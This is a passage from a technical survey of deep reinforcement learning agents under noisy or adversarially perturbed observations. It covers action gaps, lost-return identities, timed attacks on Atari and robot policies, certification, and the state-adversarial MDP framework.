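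Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Cake pays a reward of 1, but with probability ½ it moves the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining pays nothing and is safe. The value of the bad state is $-2(1+\eta)/\gamma$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. An agent that eats cake once and then abstains forever has an expected return of

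$$1 + \gamma \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \left(-\frac{2(1+\eta)}{\gamma}\right) = -\eta$$

Abstaining from the start is worth 0, so the action gap is $\eta$. An agent that eats cake at every opportunity until it reaches the bad state has a return of $-\eta/(1-\gamma/2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, eating once lowers the return by 0.1, and eating at every opportunity lowers it by 0.198. The action gap is therefore only about half the loss from eating at every opportunity. An error of about 0.1 in the estimated Q-values is enough to produce this behavior.

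Short time steps make the gaps even smaller. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and agents usually choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. Bellemare and colleagues also used a simulated bicycle with 100 decisions a second. A successful ride to a goal 1 kilometre away took at least 50,000 steps, so no single decision mattered much.

"Increasing the Action Gap" proposes changing the training rule to widen the gaps between the best action's estimated value and those of the other actions. One version, advantage learning, lowers each action's training target by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between that action's value and the best action's. On one episode of Space Invaders, this produced much larger gaps than ordinary DQN training. It also scored significantly better than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one. Those tests used clean observations, but the game controls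 sometimes ignored the agent's latest action.

Wider gaps do not by themselves prevent flips. If every Q-value doubled, each gap and its gradient would also double, so the same corruptions would flip the action. When the values are exact, advantage learning divides every gap by $1-\alpha$ but leaves the best action in each state unchanged. An observation that resembles a different valid state therefore produces the same action as it would without advantage learning, so the method cannot reduce flips from wrong-state error. It may help against off-distribution error if the network's errors on unfamiliar inputs do not grow along with the gaps.

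When the Q-values of the top two actions are close, a small change in them can switch the chosen action, but a single switch does little harm. When the gap is large, switching the action takes a larger change, and states with large gaps tend to be those where a wrong action does the most harm. This gives some protection, but experiments with well-timed attacks show that it is often insufficient.

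### How the costs add up

For a network that has learned $Q^*$ exactly, the lost return equals the sum of the costs of its individual actions. Let $s_t$ be the true state at step $t$ under corruption, and $a_t$ the action the agent takes there. Write $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of the best action. The action then costs

$$V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

This is zero for a best action and positive for any other. By the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the expected cost at step $t$ is

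$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_t) - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - r_t\right]$$

Now multiply the cost at each step by $\gamma^t$ and add up all the steps. The values form a telescoping sum:

$$V^*(s_0) - \gamma V^*(s_1) + \gamma V^*(s_1) - \gamma^2 V^*(s_2) + \gamma^2 V^*(s_2) - \dots$$

Everything cancels except $V^*(s_0)$, as long as rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. What remains is

$$V^*(s_0) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

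The left side is the clean return minus the corrupted return. The right side is the expected discounted sum of the value lost with each action along the corrupted trajectory. In his proof, Farahmand derives the same identity for an agent that acts on estimated Q-values. The identity holds for both noise and adversaries because the next state and reward depend only on the true state and the action.

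We can check this with the cake example. The agent loses 0.1 each time it eats. It is still in the original state after one step with probability ½, after two steps with probability ¼, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted number of times it eats is $1/(1-0.495)$, or 1.98, so it loses 0.198 in total, which matches the earlier result.

Ignoring discounting, twenty flips that each lower the return by 0.01 lower it by 0.2 in total, less than a single flip that lowers it by 1. An agent with fewer flips can therefore end up with the lower return. Flip counts are especially misleading in Pong because the fire button has no effect during a rally. The six actions are staying still and moving in either direction, each with and without that button. A flip between two such duplicates doesn't change the return, and the action gap may be close to zero even when moving the wrong way would lose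 the point.

The discount factor also matters when comparing these losses with game scores. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a flip that loses 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted loss, because $0.99^{500}$ is about 0.007. But a point lost at step 500 lowers the game score by a full point. For a game with a fixed end, the identity also holds without discounting, as long as the Q-values are undiscounted too.

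How much return the agent loses depends on the states it visits under corruption, so a clean run cannot reveal the loss. Suppose a robot makes several small steering errors while a pedestrian is still far away. Each error lowers the achievable return by perhaps 0.01, since the robot could still correct its course. If the corruption continues, the robot fails to correct it and ends up close to the pedestrian. A wrong turn there might lose more than 1, because the robot could miss the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and incur the penalty of 0.25 for a collision. The early losses look small because $Q^*$ measures the return the agent would get if it made no more errors.

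Real networks only approximate $Q^*$, but a similar identity gives their exact drop in return. Let $\pi$ be the nominal policy on clean observations, $V^\pi(s)$ its expected return from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$ without corruption. The same telescoping argument gives

$$\text{clean return} - \text{corrupted return} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

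Some of these terms may be negative, since a flip can improve on an imperfect policy. The network's outputs are not a reliable substitute for $Q^\pi$. To measure how much one flip reduces the return, a researcher could restart the simulator from the same true state for each of the two actions, run the clean policy afterward, and compare the returns.

### Slight errors and unfamiliar states

Farahmand uses the action gap to explain why agents often play well with rather inaccurate Q-values. If no Q-value is off by more than $e$, an agent can choose the worse of two actions only where the gap is at most $2e$, and the mistake loses at most $2e$ in value. If such states are also rare, the loss shrinks faster than the error. Suppose the proportion of states with a nonzero gap of at most $t$, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits them, is no more than $c\,t^\zeta$. The lost return is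 then at most proportional to $e^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the error reduces the bound to a quarter.

In a test on a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, each round of training reduced the error in the Q-values by about 5 per cent and the lost return by about 9 per cent.

The same reasoning applies when a network with exact Q-values receives corrupted observations, with $e$ as the largest change the corruption causes in any Q-value. This is reassuring for slight sensor noise but less so for an adversary, because a perturbation of one grey level can change the Q-values by far more than the typical gap. The bound then allows the chosen action to change in almost every state.

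The bound also contains a factor for how much more often the agent may visit a state than the optimal policy does. This factor is infinite if some policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits. A few flips may be enough to reach such a state. In Pong, for example, a few flips may leave the paddle in a corner that a good player would avoid.

Training usually covers such states poorly, so the network's Q-values there may be wrong even on exact observations, as Witty and colleagues found in Amidar. If the corruption stops, the agent returns to its clean policy but may be in a state where that policy performs badly. The evidence for this is indirect. Farahmand's factor is part of an upper bound, and Witty and colleagues put the agent in unusual states by altering the game. Neither study measured how much of the loss under corruption comes from poor play in the states that flips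 lead to.

### A few well-chosen steps

If a few changed actions account for most of the lost reward, an adversary doesn't need to attack constantly. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, on five Atari games with DQN and A3C, a method that learns action probabilities directly. Their attack perturbs the screen only when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. For a DQN, they use the softmax function to convert the Q-values into numbers that sum to 1, then subtract the smallest from the largest. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the attacker searches for a small perturbation that makes the worst action look best. The perturbation's maximum size was about 0.007, or just under two grey levels.

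On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the reward. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

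The attack uses the difference between the best and worst actions because its goal is to force the worst one. The action gap would be a poor guide in a game with duplicate actions. In terms of the lost-return identity, the attacker looks for the steps where a flip would lose the most return, but estimates that loss from the network's own Q-values. The attacker also considers each step separately, so it may ignore a flip that loses little return itself but leads to a more damaging mistake later.

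A second attack in the same paper steers the agent towards a chosen target state. A video prediction model forecasts the screens that different action sequences would produce, and a planner picks a sequence that leads to the target. The attacker perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the planned action, then makes a new plan from the next state. The attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies are hard to predict. The targets came from random sequences of actions, so the experiment measured how well the attacker could steer the agent, not how much harm the attack could do.

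*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines the two ideas. The attacker predicts the coming states and the agent's actions, estimates the damage from each possible attack, and picks the most harmful one. A successful attack took two steps in Pong and Breakout and one in the driving simulator TORCS. A second method, which trains a model to recognise critical moments, needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot tasks. These step counts are not comparable with the 25 per cent that Lin and colleagues report, which is the share of steps needed to do as much harm as attacking at every step.

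The same results are more encouraging for sensor noise. Noise is not timed to do harm, so many of the action changes it causes will happen when they have little effect on the return. But a fault that occurs mainly in critical situations, such as a camera that blurs at close range, could resemble a well-timed attack.

### Bounding the total loss

A guarantee has to cover every allowed corruption, including those no attacker has tried. Zhang and colleagues give one for their model of corrupted observations, which they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Their bound uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. For any policy $\pi$ and any starting state, the most harmful adversary reduces the expected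 return by at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \;\max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in one step. If the corruption can barely change the policy's action probabilities in any state, the loss is small.

A greedy DQN gives one action probability 1 and the others 0, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it flips. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies this distance by $2(1 + 0.99/0.0001)\,R_{\max} = 19{,}802\,R_{\max}$. But the return always lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $+100\,R_{\max}$, so no policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$. If the action can flip in even one state, the bound is about 99 times the largest possible loss.

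In a three-state example from the same paper, with rewards of 0 and 1, the adversary reduces the return of the best clean policy from 100 to 0. The bound for that policy is 19,802.

Lowering the discount factor doesn't help, because the bound's constant exceeds the largest possible loss, $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a greedy policy, the bound is therefore informative only if no action can change in any state, and the loss is then zero. The bound is more useful for stochastic policies. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it falls below the largest possible loss once the distance is below about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also use the bound to justify a training penalty on changes in the policy.

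The constant is so large because it allows for the largest possible loss at every step. One wrong action can lower the return by up to about $200\,R_{\max}$, and the discounted number of steps is 100, which gives about $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. But an agent cannot lose its entire return more than once. For an exact network, the lost-return identity gives a better bound if the loss from each wrong action is known to be small. If no wrong action lowers the return by more than 0.01, the total loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 1, even if every action changes. It would be hard to establish such a limit for all the states of an Atari game.

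A practical alternative is to check the states the agent visits. The action certification rate is the proportion of actions during a run that provably stay the same under every corruption within the budget. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a max-norm budget of 1/255, the rate for an ordinary DQN was 0 in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. A rate of 0 means that the method could not prove that any action would stay the same, not that every action would change. The cause may be a weak network or a loose proof.

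If the certification rate is 1 over a complete clean run, the agent is guaranteed the same reward under any corruption the certificates cover, given the same chance events in the game. Its first action does not change, so it reaches the same next state, where its action is also certified, and so on to the end of the run. The agent never reaches states outside the run, so they do not need to be certified.

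With a rate of 0.98, the guarantee is much weaker. A 1,000-step episode would contain 20 actions without a certificate, any of which might lose the game. If the first of these actions changes at step 50, the agent may leave its original path, and the certificates for the remaining 950 steps may apply to states it never reaches. Wu and colleagues therefore treat guaranteeing an action and guaranteeing the total reward as separate problems, and they certify the total reward by bounding it over whole trajectories.

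## How much reward nominal policies lose in experiments

In theory, a nominal policy can lose anything from none to all of its return when its observations are corrupted, and experiments have come close to both extremes. Faint random noise left one trained agent's Pong score unchanged, but an attacker made a DQN lose every game 21–0 with changes of one grey level per pixel. Such scores mean little without details of the experimental set-up, because the experimenters choose both the corruption and its size.

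### The 2017 attacks

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained agents in the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with A3C and TRPO, which both learn action probabilities directly. For each game and method they started five training runs from different random weights and kept up to three of the best agents. Each score is an average over ten episodes.

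Huang and colleagues used FGSM on every frame. FGSM computes the perturbation from how the agent's action probabilities change with each pixel. A greedy DQN gives its best action a probability of 1, and a tiny change in the input almost never alters that, so the gradient is zero. They therefore computed the attack from the softmax of the Q-values.

With a max-norm budget of 0.001, the attack cut the return by half or more in many cases. This budget is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the image to 8 bits removes the perturbation. Very small changes can therefore alter a network's decisions, but an attacker could exploit this only by changing the pixel values after the camera or emulator has produced the image.

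Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels, under an $\ell_1$ budget. An average of 0.001 per input gives a total of 28.2, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. For a given budget, these attacks reduced the return the most. In one Pong frame, the best $\ell_1$ perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN missed the real ball.

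DQN agents were more vulnerable than agents trained with other methods, especially to max-norm attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. But Lin and colleagues, who chose when to attack and tried to make the agent take the worst action, found A3C more vulnerable than DQN in Pong. The ranking of training methods may therefore depend on the attack.

Attackers who lacked the target's weights did less damage. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to another trained on the same game. The attack was weaker when the two agents differed only in their training run, and weaker still when they had learned by different methods. In most games it still reduced the return significantly, particularly with larger budgets. The concentrated attacks usually lost very little of their effect.

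Kos and Song (2017) compared crafted perturbations with random noise in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. They used an A3C agent that played Pong from a single frame of 42 × 42 pixels, so their thresholds may not apply to a DQN. For the noise, they added a random amount between 0 and a maximum to every pixel. A maximum of 0.02, or about five grey levels, had little effect, while 0.05 severely reduced the score. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, so noise had to be more than twenty times as large to do serious harm. Since the noise was never negative, it also brightened the whole picture, which may explain part of the damage at 0.05.

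The timing of the attack mattered too. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. But when Kos and Song computed a perturbation on one frame and reused it on the next nine, it was as harmful as computing a new one for every frame. In another test, they attacked only when the agent's estimate of future reward exceeded 1.4. This perturbed about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than perturbing about 125 frames at regular intervals.

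Kos and Song also mapped the agent's choices around a single frame, moving the input along the direction of the attack and along a random direction. The preferred action changed repeatedly over short distances, even after they merged the actions that have the same effect in Pong.

More recent measurements also suggest that small random noise does little harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2021, reports a Pong score of 20.6 without noise and 20.7 with random noise of size 0.001. The average score was about 4 per cent lower in Qbert with noise of 0.002, about 5 per cent lower in BeamRider with noise of 0.008, and 19 per cent lower in Space Invaders with noise of 0.014, or between three and four grey levels. These drops are smaller than the reported spread of the clean scores, so chance could account for them.

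### A pole, a pedestrian and a Pong ball

To test CARRL, their decision rule for trained DQNs, Everett and colleagues first measured how the unprotected DQN performed on three quite different tasks.

The simplest task is cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or 200 steps have passed. The network has only two layers of four units each, and it receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Everett and colleagues trained it on clean observations, then corrupted all four inputs, with the same maximum corruption for each, and averaged the results over 200 random starting conditions.

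| Observations in cartpole | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 200 |
| Adversary with budget 0.075 | 105 |
| Uniform noise of up to ±0.5 | 145 |

The adversary used a single FGSM step towards the action with the lowest Q-value, which in a two-action task is the action the agent would not have chosen.

The simulator measures the pole's angle in radians, so a budget of 0.075 allows an error of about 4 degrees, a third of the tilt that ends the episode. Noise of 0.5 is almost 29 degrees, enough to make an upright pole appear to have already fallen. Yet the agent lost 55 steps under the noise and 95 under the much smaller adversarial perturbation. This is probably because the noise shifts the angle left at some steps and right at others, so the agent has a chance to undo a wrong push, while the adversarial perturbation favours the wrong push at every step.

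With CARRL's decision rule, the same network still earned a reward of 200 under the attack with a budget of 0.075, so the corrupted readings contained enough information to balance the pole.

In the pedestrian task, the corruption affected only the other agent's horizontal position, two numbers in the network's input. The robot still received exact information about its goal and the other agent's velocity. The DQN had two layers of 64 units and trained for 400,000 steps, with settings that Everett and colleagues chose through 100 rounds of automatic tuning. During training, the other agent followed one of several fixed policies, such as standing still or moving out of the robot's way. In the tests, it walked straight to its goal at constant speed, so the robot had to do all the avoiding.

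Collisions increased sharply and the average reward fell as the corruption grew, under both the adversary and uniform noise. The tests included an adversarial budget of 0.23 per coordinate and noise of up to 0.5. Each result averages 100 trials with different starting positions, goals and sizes of the two agents. The reward is −0.25 for a collision and 1 for reaching the goal, so ten more collisions in 100 trials lower the average by 0.125 if the robot would otherwise have reached its goal. The average can also fall without more collisions, because a robot that wanders until time runs out receives 0.

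The Pong adversary in the same study did not use gradients. It found the ball by its brightness in each of the last four frames and moved it down by a fixed number of pixels, from 0 to 7, keeping it inside the playing area. The DQN then positioned its paddle too low and missed. Everett and colleagues played 50 games for each setting, and the average score fell as the shift grew. The original screen is 210 pixels high and the network's input is 84, so even a 7-pixel shift moved the ball less than 3 pixels in the input.

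### One grey level per pixel

Zhang and colleagues measured the largest losses. They introduced SA-DQN, a method that trains a Q-network to keep choosing the same action when its observations change slightly, and compared it with an ordinary DQN. The ordinary DQN was improved with Double DQN, which reduces the overestimation of Q-values, and with a replay buffer that favours steps with large errors. It was trained on 6 million frames of each game.

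In the tests, the attacker used ten steps of PGD on each observation and could change every pixel by up to 1/255, or one grey level. The attack was untargeted, meaning it was designed to move the agent away from its preferred action but not to find the most harmful alternative. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes in three of the four games.

| Game | Clean return | Corrupted return |
|---|---|---|
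| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1308.4 | 56.4 |

In Pong, the agent won all 50 clean games without conceding a point and lost all 50 corrupted games without scoring, for a reward of −21 in each loss. Sun and Zheng's later test with the same budget also ended at −21, so the result doesn't depend on one research group's network.

Freeway shows why an untargeted attack can be enough. The player earns a point each time they guide a chicken across a busy road, and can move it up, move it down or keep it still. If moving up is nearly always the right action, either of the other two will keep the chicken from crossing. BankHeist has more ways to earn points, and the agent kept about 4 per cent of its clean return in that game.

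These scores also help explain why the same networks have an action certification rate of 0. Real perturbations within the budget changed enough actions to lose the games, so a loose proof can't be the only reason.

### Two ways to lose at Pong

Corrupted screens made the DQNs in both studies lose at Pong, but for different reasons. When Everett and colleagues lowered the ball, the loss came from wrong-state error. Larger shifts caused larger losses because a paddle that is only slightly too low may still hit the ball.

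Zhang and colleagues left the ball where it was, so the right action stayed the same and the loss came from off-distribution error.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the true state and the perturbed observation usually have the same best action, and that exceptions are extremely rare in complex tasks. They support this with experiments using FGSM and PGD attacks. If they are right, an agent with exact Q-values would lose little reward under such attacks, and ordinary DQNs collapse because of errors in their learned Q-values. The argument doesn't extend to corruption that moves a ball by several pixels, which often does change the best action.

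The two perturbation sets barely overlap. Moving the ball changes some pixels by more than a budget of one grey level allows, and an adversary that can only move the ball can't produce faint pixel patterns. Passing one test is therefore no evidence that a policy would pass the other.

Huang and colleagues' fake ball falls between these cases. Pong never shows two balls at once, so the input is off-distribution, but the DQN responded much as it would to a real ball in the lower position.

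The shifted ball is in one respect less severe than it looks, because at each setting the adversary lowered the ball by the same amount, except near the edge of the playing area. An agent that knew this amount could add it back. A real adversary could vary the shift from one moment to the next, which the experiment didn't test.

### Noise and moved cameras in recent benchmarks

Most Atari experiments suggest that random noise does little harm, but results from simulated robots suggest it can do much more. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results from Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, for a PPO agent trained without noise to make HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, run. One test added Gaussian noise only to the agent's observations, and another added it only to its actions.

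| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with noisy observations | Return with noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5751 | 5751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3072 |

At a standard deviation of 0.10, observation noise removed 84 per cent of the return and action noise removed 34 per cent. Wibowo and colleagues point out that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the same standard deviation can be a stronger disturbance in one place than in the other. Still, an agent trained on exact observations lost most of its return to observation noise that was not designed to harm it.

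The same noise might affect a nominal DQN more or less than a HalfCheetah policy. Small observation errors often leave a DQN's action unchanged, but HalfCheetah's actions are continuous forces at the joints, so even a small error can change them slightly at every step.

A gridworld experiment by the same group did include a DQN. The agent had to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid, and it observed the walls, obstacles and goal in a small window around it. After 250 episodes, Wibowo and colleagues shifted the contents of the window by one cell along both axes but left the grid itself unchanged. Anything that moved past one edge of the window reappeared at the opposite edge. This shift caused the DQN's sharpest drop among the five kinds of change they tested.

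The DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes averaged 0.479 with the shifted window and 0.687 without it. The two conditions were identical for the first 250 episodes, so the whole difference came from the last 150, where the success rates differed by about 0.55 on average. A frozen policy may lose more, because the agent in the experiment kept learning and partly recovered.

Moving a camera can have a similar effect on agents that learn from images. Wibowo and colleagues also analysed published results for Adroit, a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand, in which six methods were trained with one camera view and run with another. After an easy change of view, the methods lost between 9 and 32 per cent of their success rate. After a harder one, five of the six lost between 73 and 81 per cent, and the sixth lost 43 per cent. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues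 read the training success rates off published graphs. The max-norm is not a natural measure of a camera move, since nearly every pixel may change by a large amount while the scene remains the same.

### A weak attack can hide a large loss

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of policy. The clearest example is Zhang and colleagues' tests of ordinary PPO agents controlling simulated walking robots. Within each row of the table, the agent and budget are the same, and the attacks differ only in how they choose the corrupted observation.

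| Robot | Budget | Clean | Random noise | Critic attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 4469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1140 | 1036 |

The critic attack uses the agent's learned value function to find a harmful observation. PPO's value function is poorly suited to this because it estimates the value of a state, while the attacker needs the value of taking the wrong action in the true state. The maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, without using values. Robust Sarsa first trains a new Q-network for the frozen policy, with a penalty that keeps the network's values from changing abruptly when the action changes slightly. It then uses this network to search for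 observations that lead to low-valued actions.

On Walker2d, the critic attack reduced the agent's return by less than 1 per cent, but Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80 per cent, so testing only the critic attack would have missed the larger loss. On Humanoid, the average return was higher under random noise and the critic attack than on clean observations, but this is probably chance because the clean returns varied so much between episodes.

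Large measured losses are more conclusive than small ones. The score of −21 in Pong is solid evidence of a severe weakness, and no stronger attack could lower it. The cartpole score of 105 is less conclusive because it comes from a single gradient step, and a more thorough search might have found a more harmful corrupted observation.

Attacks are still improving. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, choose each perturbation based on the previous ones, so that a series of small changes serves one goal. They report a modest improvement of about 3 per cent over an earlier attack that also accounts for future rewards. Their tests cover Atari games, simulated robots and a football game. Where a nominal DQN already gets the lowest possible score, a stronger attack can't reduce it further.

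### How far the numbers carry over

The size of the budget is partly a matter of convention. One grey level is the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, but it doesn't correspond to the error of any particular camera. In cartpole, Everett and colleagues used the same limit for an angle, a position and two speeds, though a real sensor is unlikely to be equally accurate for all four. Their graphs of reward against budget are more useful than a single score, because a designer can look up the reward at the error expected from an actual sensor. The Atari scores of Zhang and colleagues show that one grey level is enough to ruin the nominal policy, but not how much smaller a change would also have ruined it.

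Most of the large losses also required an attacker who had the target network's weights and knew the true observation before changing it. The attacks of Huang and colleagues were weaker without the weights. An attacker can shift the Pong ball without the weights, but needs access to the images and enough knowledge of the game to recognise the ball.

Another limitation is the small number of trained networks. Everett and colleagues used random seeds to vary the starting conditions of the test episodes, so their averages are weak evidence of how a second DQN, trained from different starting weights, would have performed. This matters most for cartpole, where a network with so few units could easily turn out differently if retrained. The spreads Zhang and colleagues report for their DQNs also measure variation between episodes.

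Zhang and colleagues were more careful with DDPG, a method for continuous actions whose results vary widely between training runs. They trained 11 agents for each task and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. That attack lowered the return of ordinary DDPG agents from 1000 to 92 on a pendulum-balancing task, at a budget of 0.3, and from 1487 to 142 on the four-legged robot Ant, at a budget of 0.2.

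The choice of games is narrow as well. Pong appears in nearly all of the Atari studies and is the only game in two of them. It is convenient because a good DQN reaches the maximum score and the cause of a lost point is easy to identify. However, a paddle in the wrong place at the wrong moment loses the point. Nominal policies also collapse in BankHeist and Freeway, but these games are too few to establish how much a typical Atari agent would lose, let alone a robot with a few noisy sensors.

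## What the best policy would be if corruption were expected

A nominal policy may collapse under corrupted observations because it approximates the right policy poorly, in which case a better-trained network would choose well from the same observations. It may also collapse because it solves a different problem. $Q^*$ gives the returns of an agent that always observes its true state, so an agent that expects corruption might have to act differently even if it knew $Q^*$ exactly. To decide between these explanations, we need to know whether a best policy under corruption exists and what it looks like.

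### A decision process with an adversary

The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues adds a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$ to the usual states $S$, actions $A$, rewards $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and discount factor $\gamma$. An adversary uses a function $\nu$ to pick an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$ for each true state $s$. The agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the reward and next state depend on $a$ and $s$. The adversary knows the policy $\pi$ and chooses $\nu$ to make the policy's expected return as low as possible.

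For a fixed policy, the worst-case value $\tilde V(s)$ satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with a minimum over observations:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

One can find these values by starting with 0 for every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this calculation is a contraction, so each round multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the error starts at no more than 100 and is below 1 after 459 rounds. Each round requires checking every allowed observation in every state, which is feasible for a small table but not for Atari screens.

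The proof treats the adversary as a second learner whose actions are the observations it can present and whose reward is the negative of the agent's reward. If the agent's policy is fixed and has no memory, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has a best strategy that is deterministic and depends only on the current true state.

### An example with three states

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a fixed one, as a small example from the same paper shows. It has three states and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may present any state as any other. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix are inconsistent, but this version reproduces its values.)

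With exact observations, the best policy is to move in state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. The agent then earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from any starting state. The adversary can reduce this to 0 by presenting state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, which makes the agent stay in state 1 and move in states 2 and 3.

| Policy under the worst adversary | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
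|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin at each step has a 50 per cent chance of a reward in every state, so it earns 50 whatever the adversary does. Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost return is zero for this agent, because its action probabilities never change with the observation.

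In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one from every starting state, but no deterministic policy does so here. There are eight deterministic policies without memory, and six of them choose different actions for different observations. The adversary can hold each of those six to 0, because in every state it can present an observation that leads to the wrong action. The other two, always staying and always moving, both earn less than coin-tossing from state 1. Randomness helps because the adversary has to choose the observation before the coin lands.

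This example also has no best stationary policy. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same observation, and the best one would have to do at least as well as every other from every starting state. It would need to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does, and at least 50 from state 1, as coin-tossing does. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must be certain to stay at all three observations, because the adversary can present any of them there. But it then never leaves state 1 and earns 0 there.

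Choosing a policy means deciding how much return from one state to give up for return from another. An agent that moves with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever it observes, earns 60.7 from state 1, 65.9 from state 2 and 63.4 from state 3, so coin-tossing is not a good compromise. Zhang and colleagues do not give these figures, but they follow from the same rewards and transitions. When observations are clean, the agent still earns only these amounts, while the nominal policy earns 100.

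### Random observations and memory

The paper also doesn't cover random observations, where the agent observes state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability whatever the true state is. The nominal policy then moves on a third of the steps and stays on the rest. If the agent is equally likely to start in any state, it remains equally likely to be in any of them, because moving only rotates the states. Its chance of a reward is 1/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in states 2 and 3, which averages to 5/9 per step and gives an average return of 55.6.

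Always staying averages 66.7 over the three starting states, so the nominal policy is not the best choice here either. But although it earned 0 under the adversary, here it does better than coin-tossing, which still earns 50. A policy's rank therefore depends on the kind of corruption as well as its size.

An agent that sees and remembers its rewards can do much better. It ignores the observations and stays once. If it earns 1, it must be in state 2 or 3, so it keeps staying and earns 100. If it earns nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves, earns 1, and stays in state 2 from then on. It misses only one reward, so its return is 99. These returns are the same under the adversary, because the agent never uses the corrupted observations.

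Zhang and colleagues suggest studying history-dependent policies in later work. But even with memory, no policy is best from every starting state. An agent that moves first would earn 100 from state 1 but at most 99 from state 2. A frozen DQN cannot follow either strategy, because its only memory is a stack of four frames, which contains no past rewards or actions.

### Acting on a belief

The example with random observations is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). This model adds a fixed probability $O(o|s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. Since one observation may not identify the state, the agent keeps a belief $b(s)$, which is the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the belief becomes

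$$b'(s') \propto O(o|s') \sum_s p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

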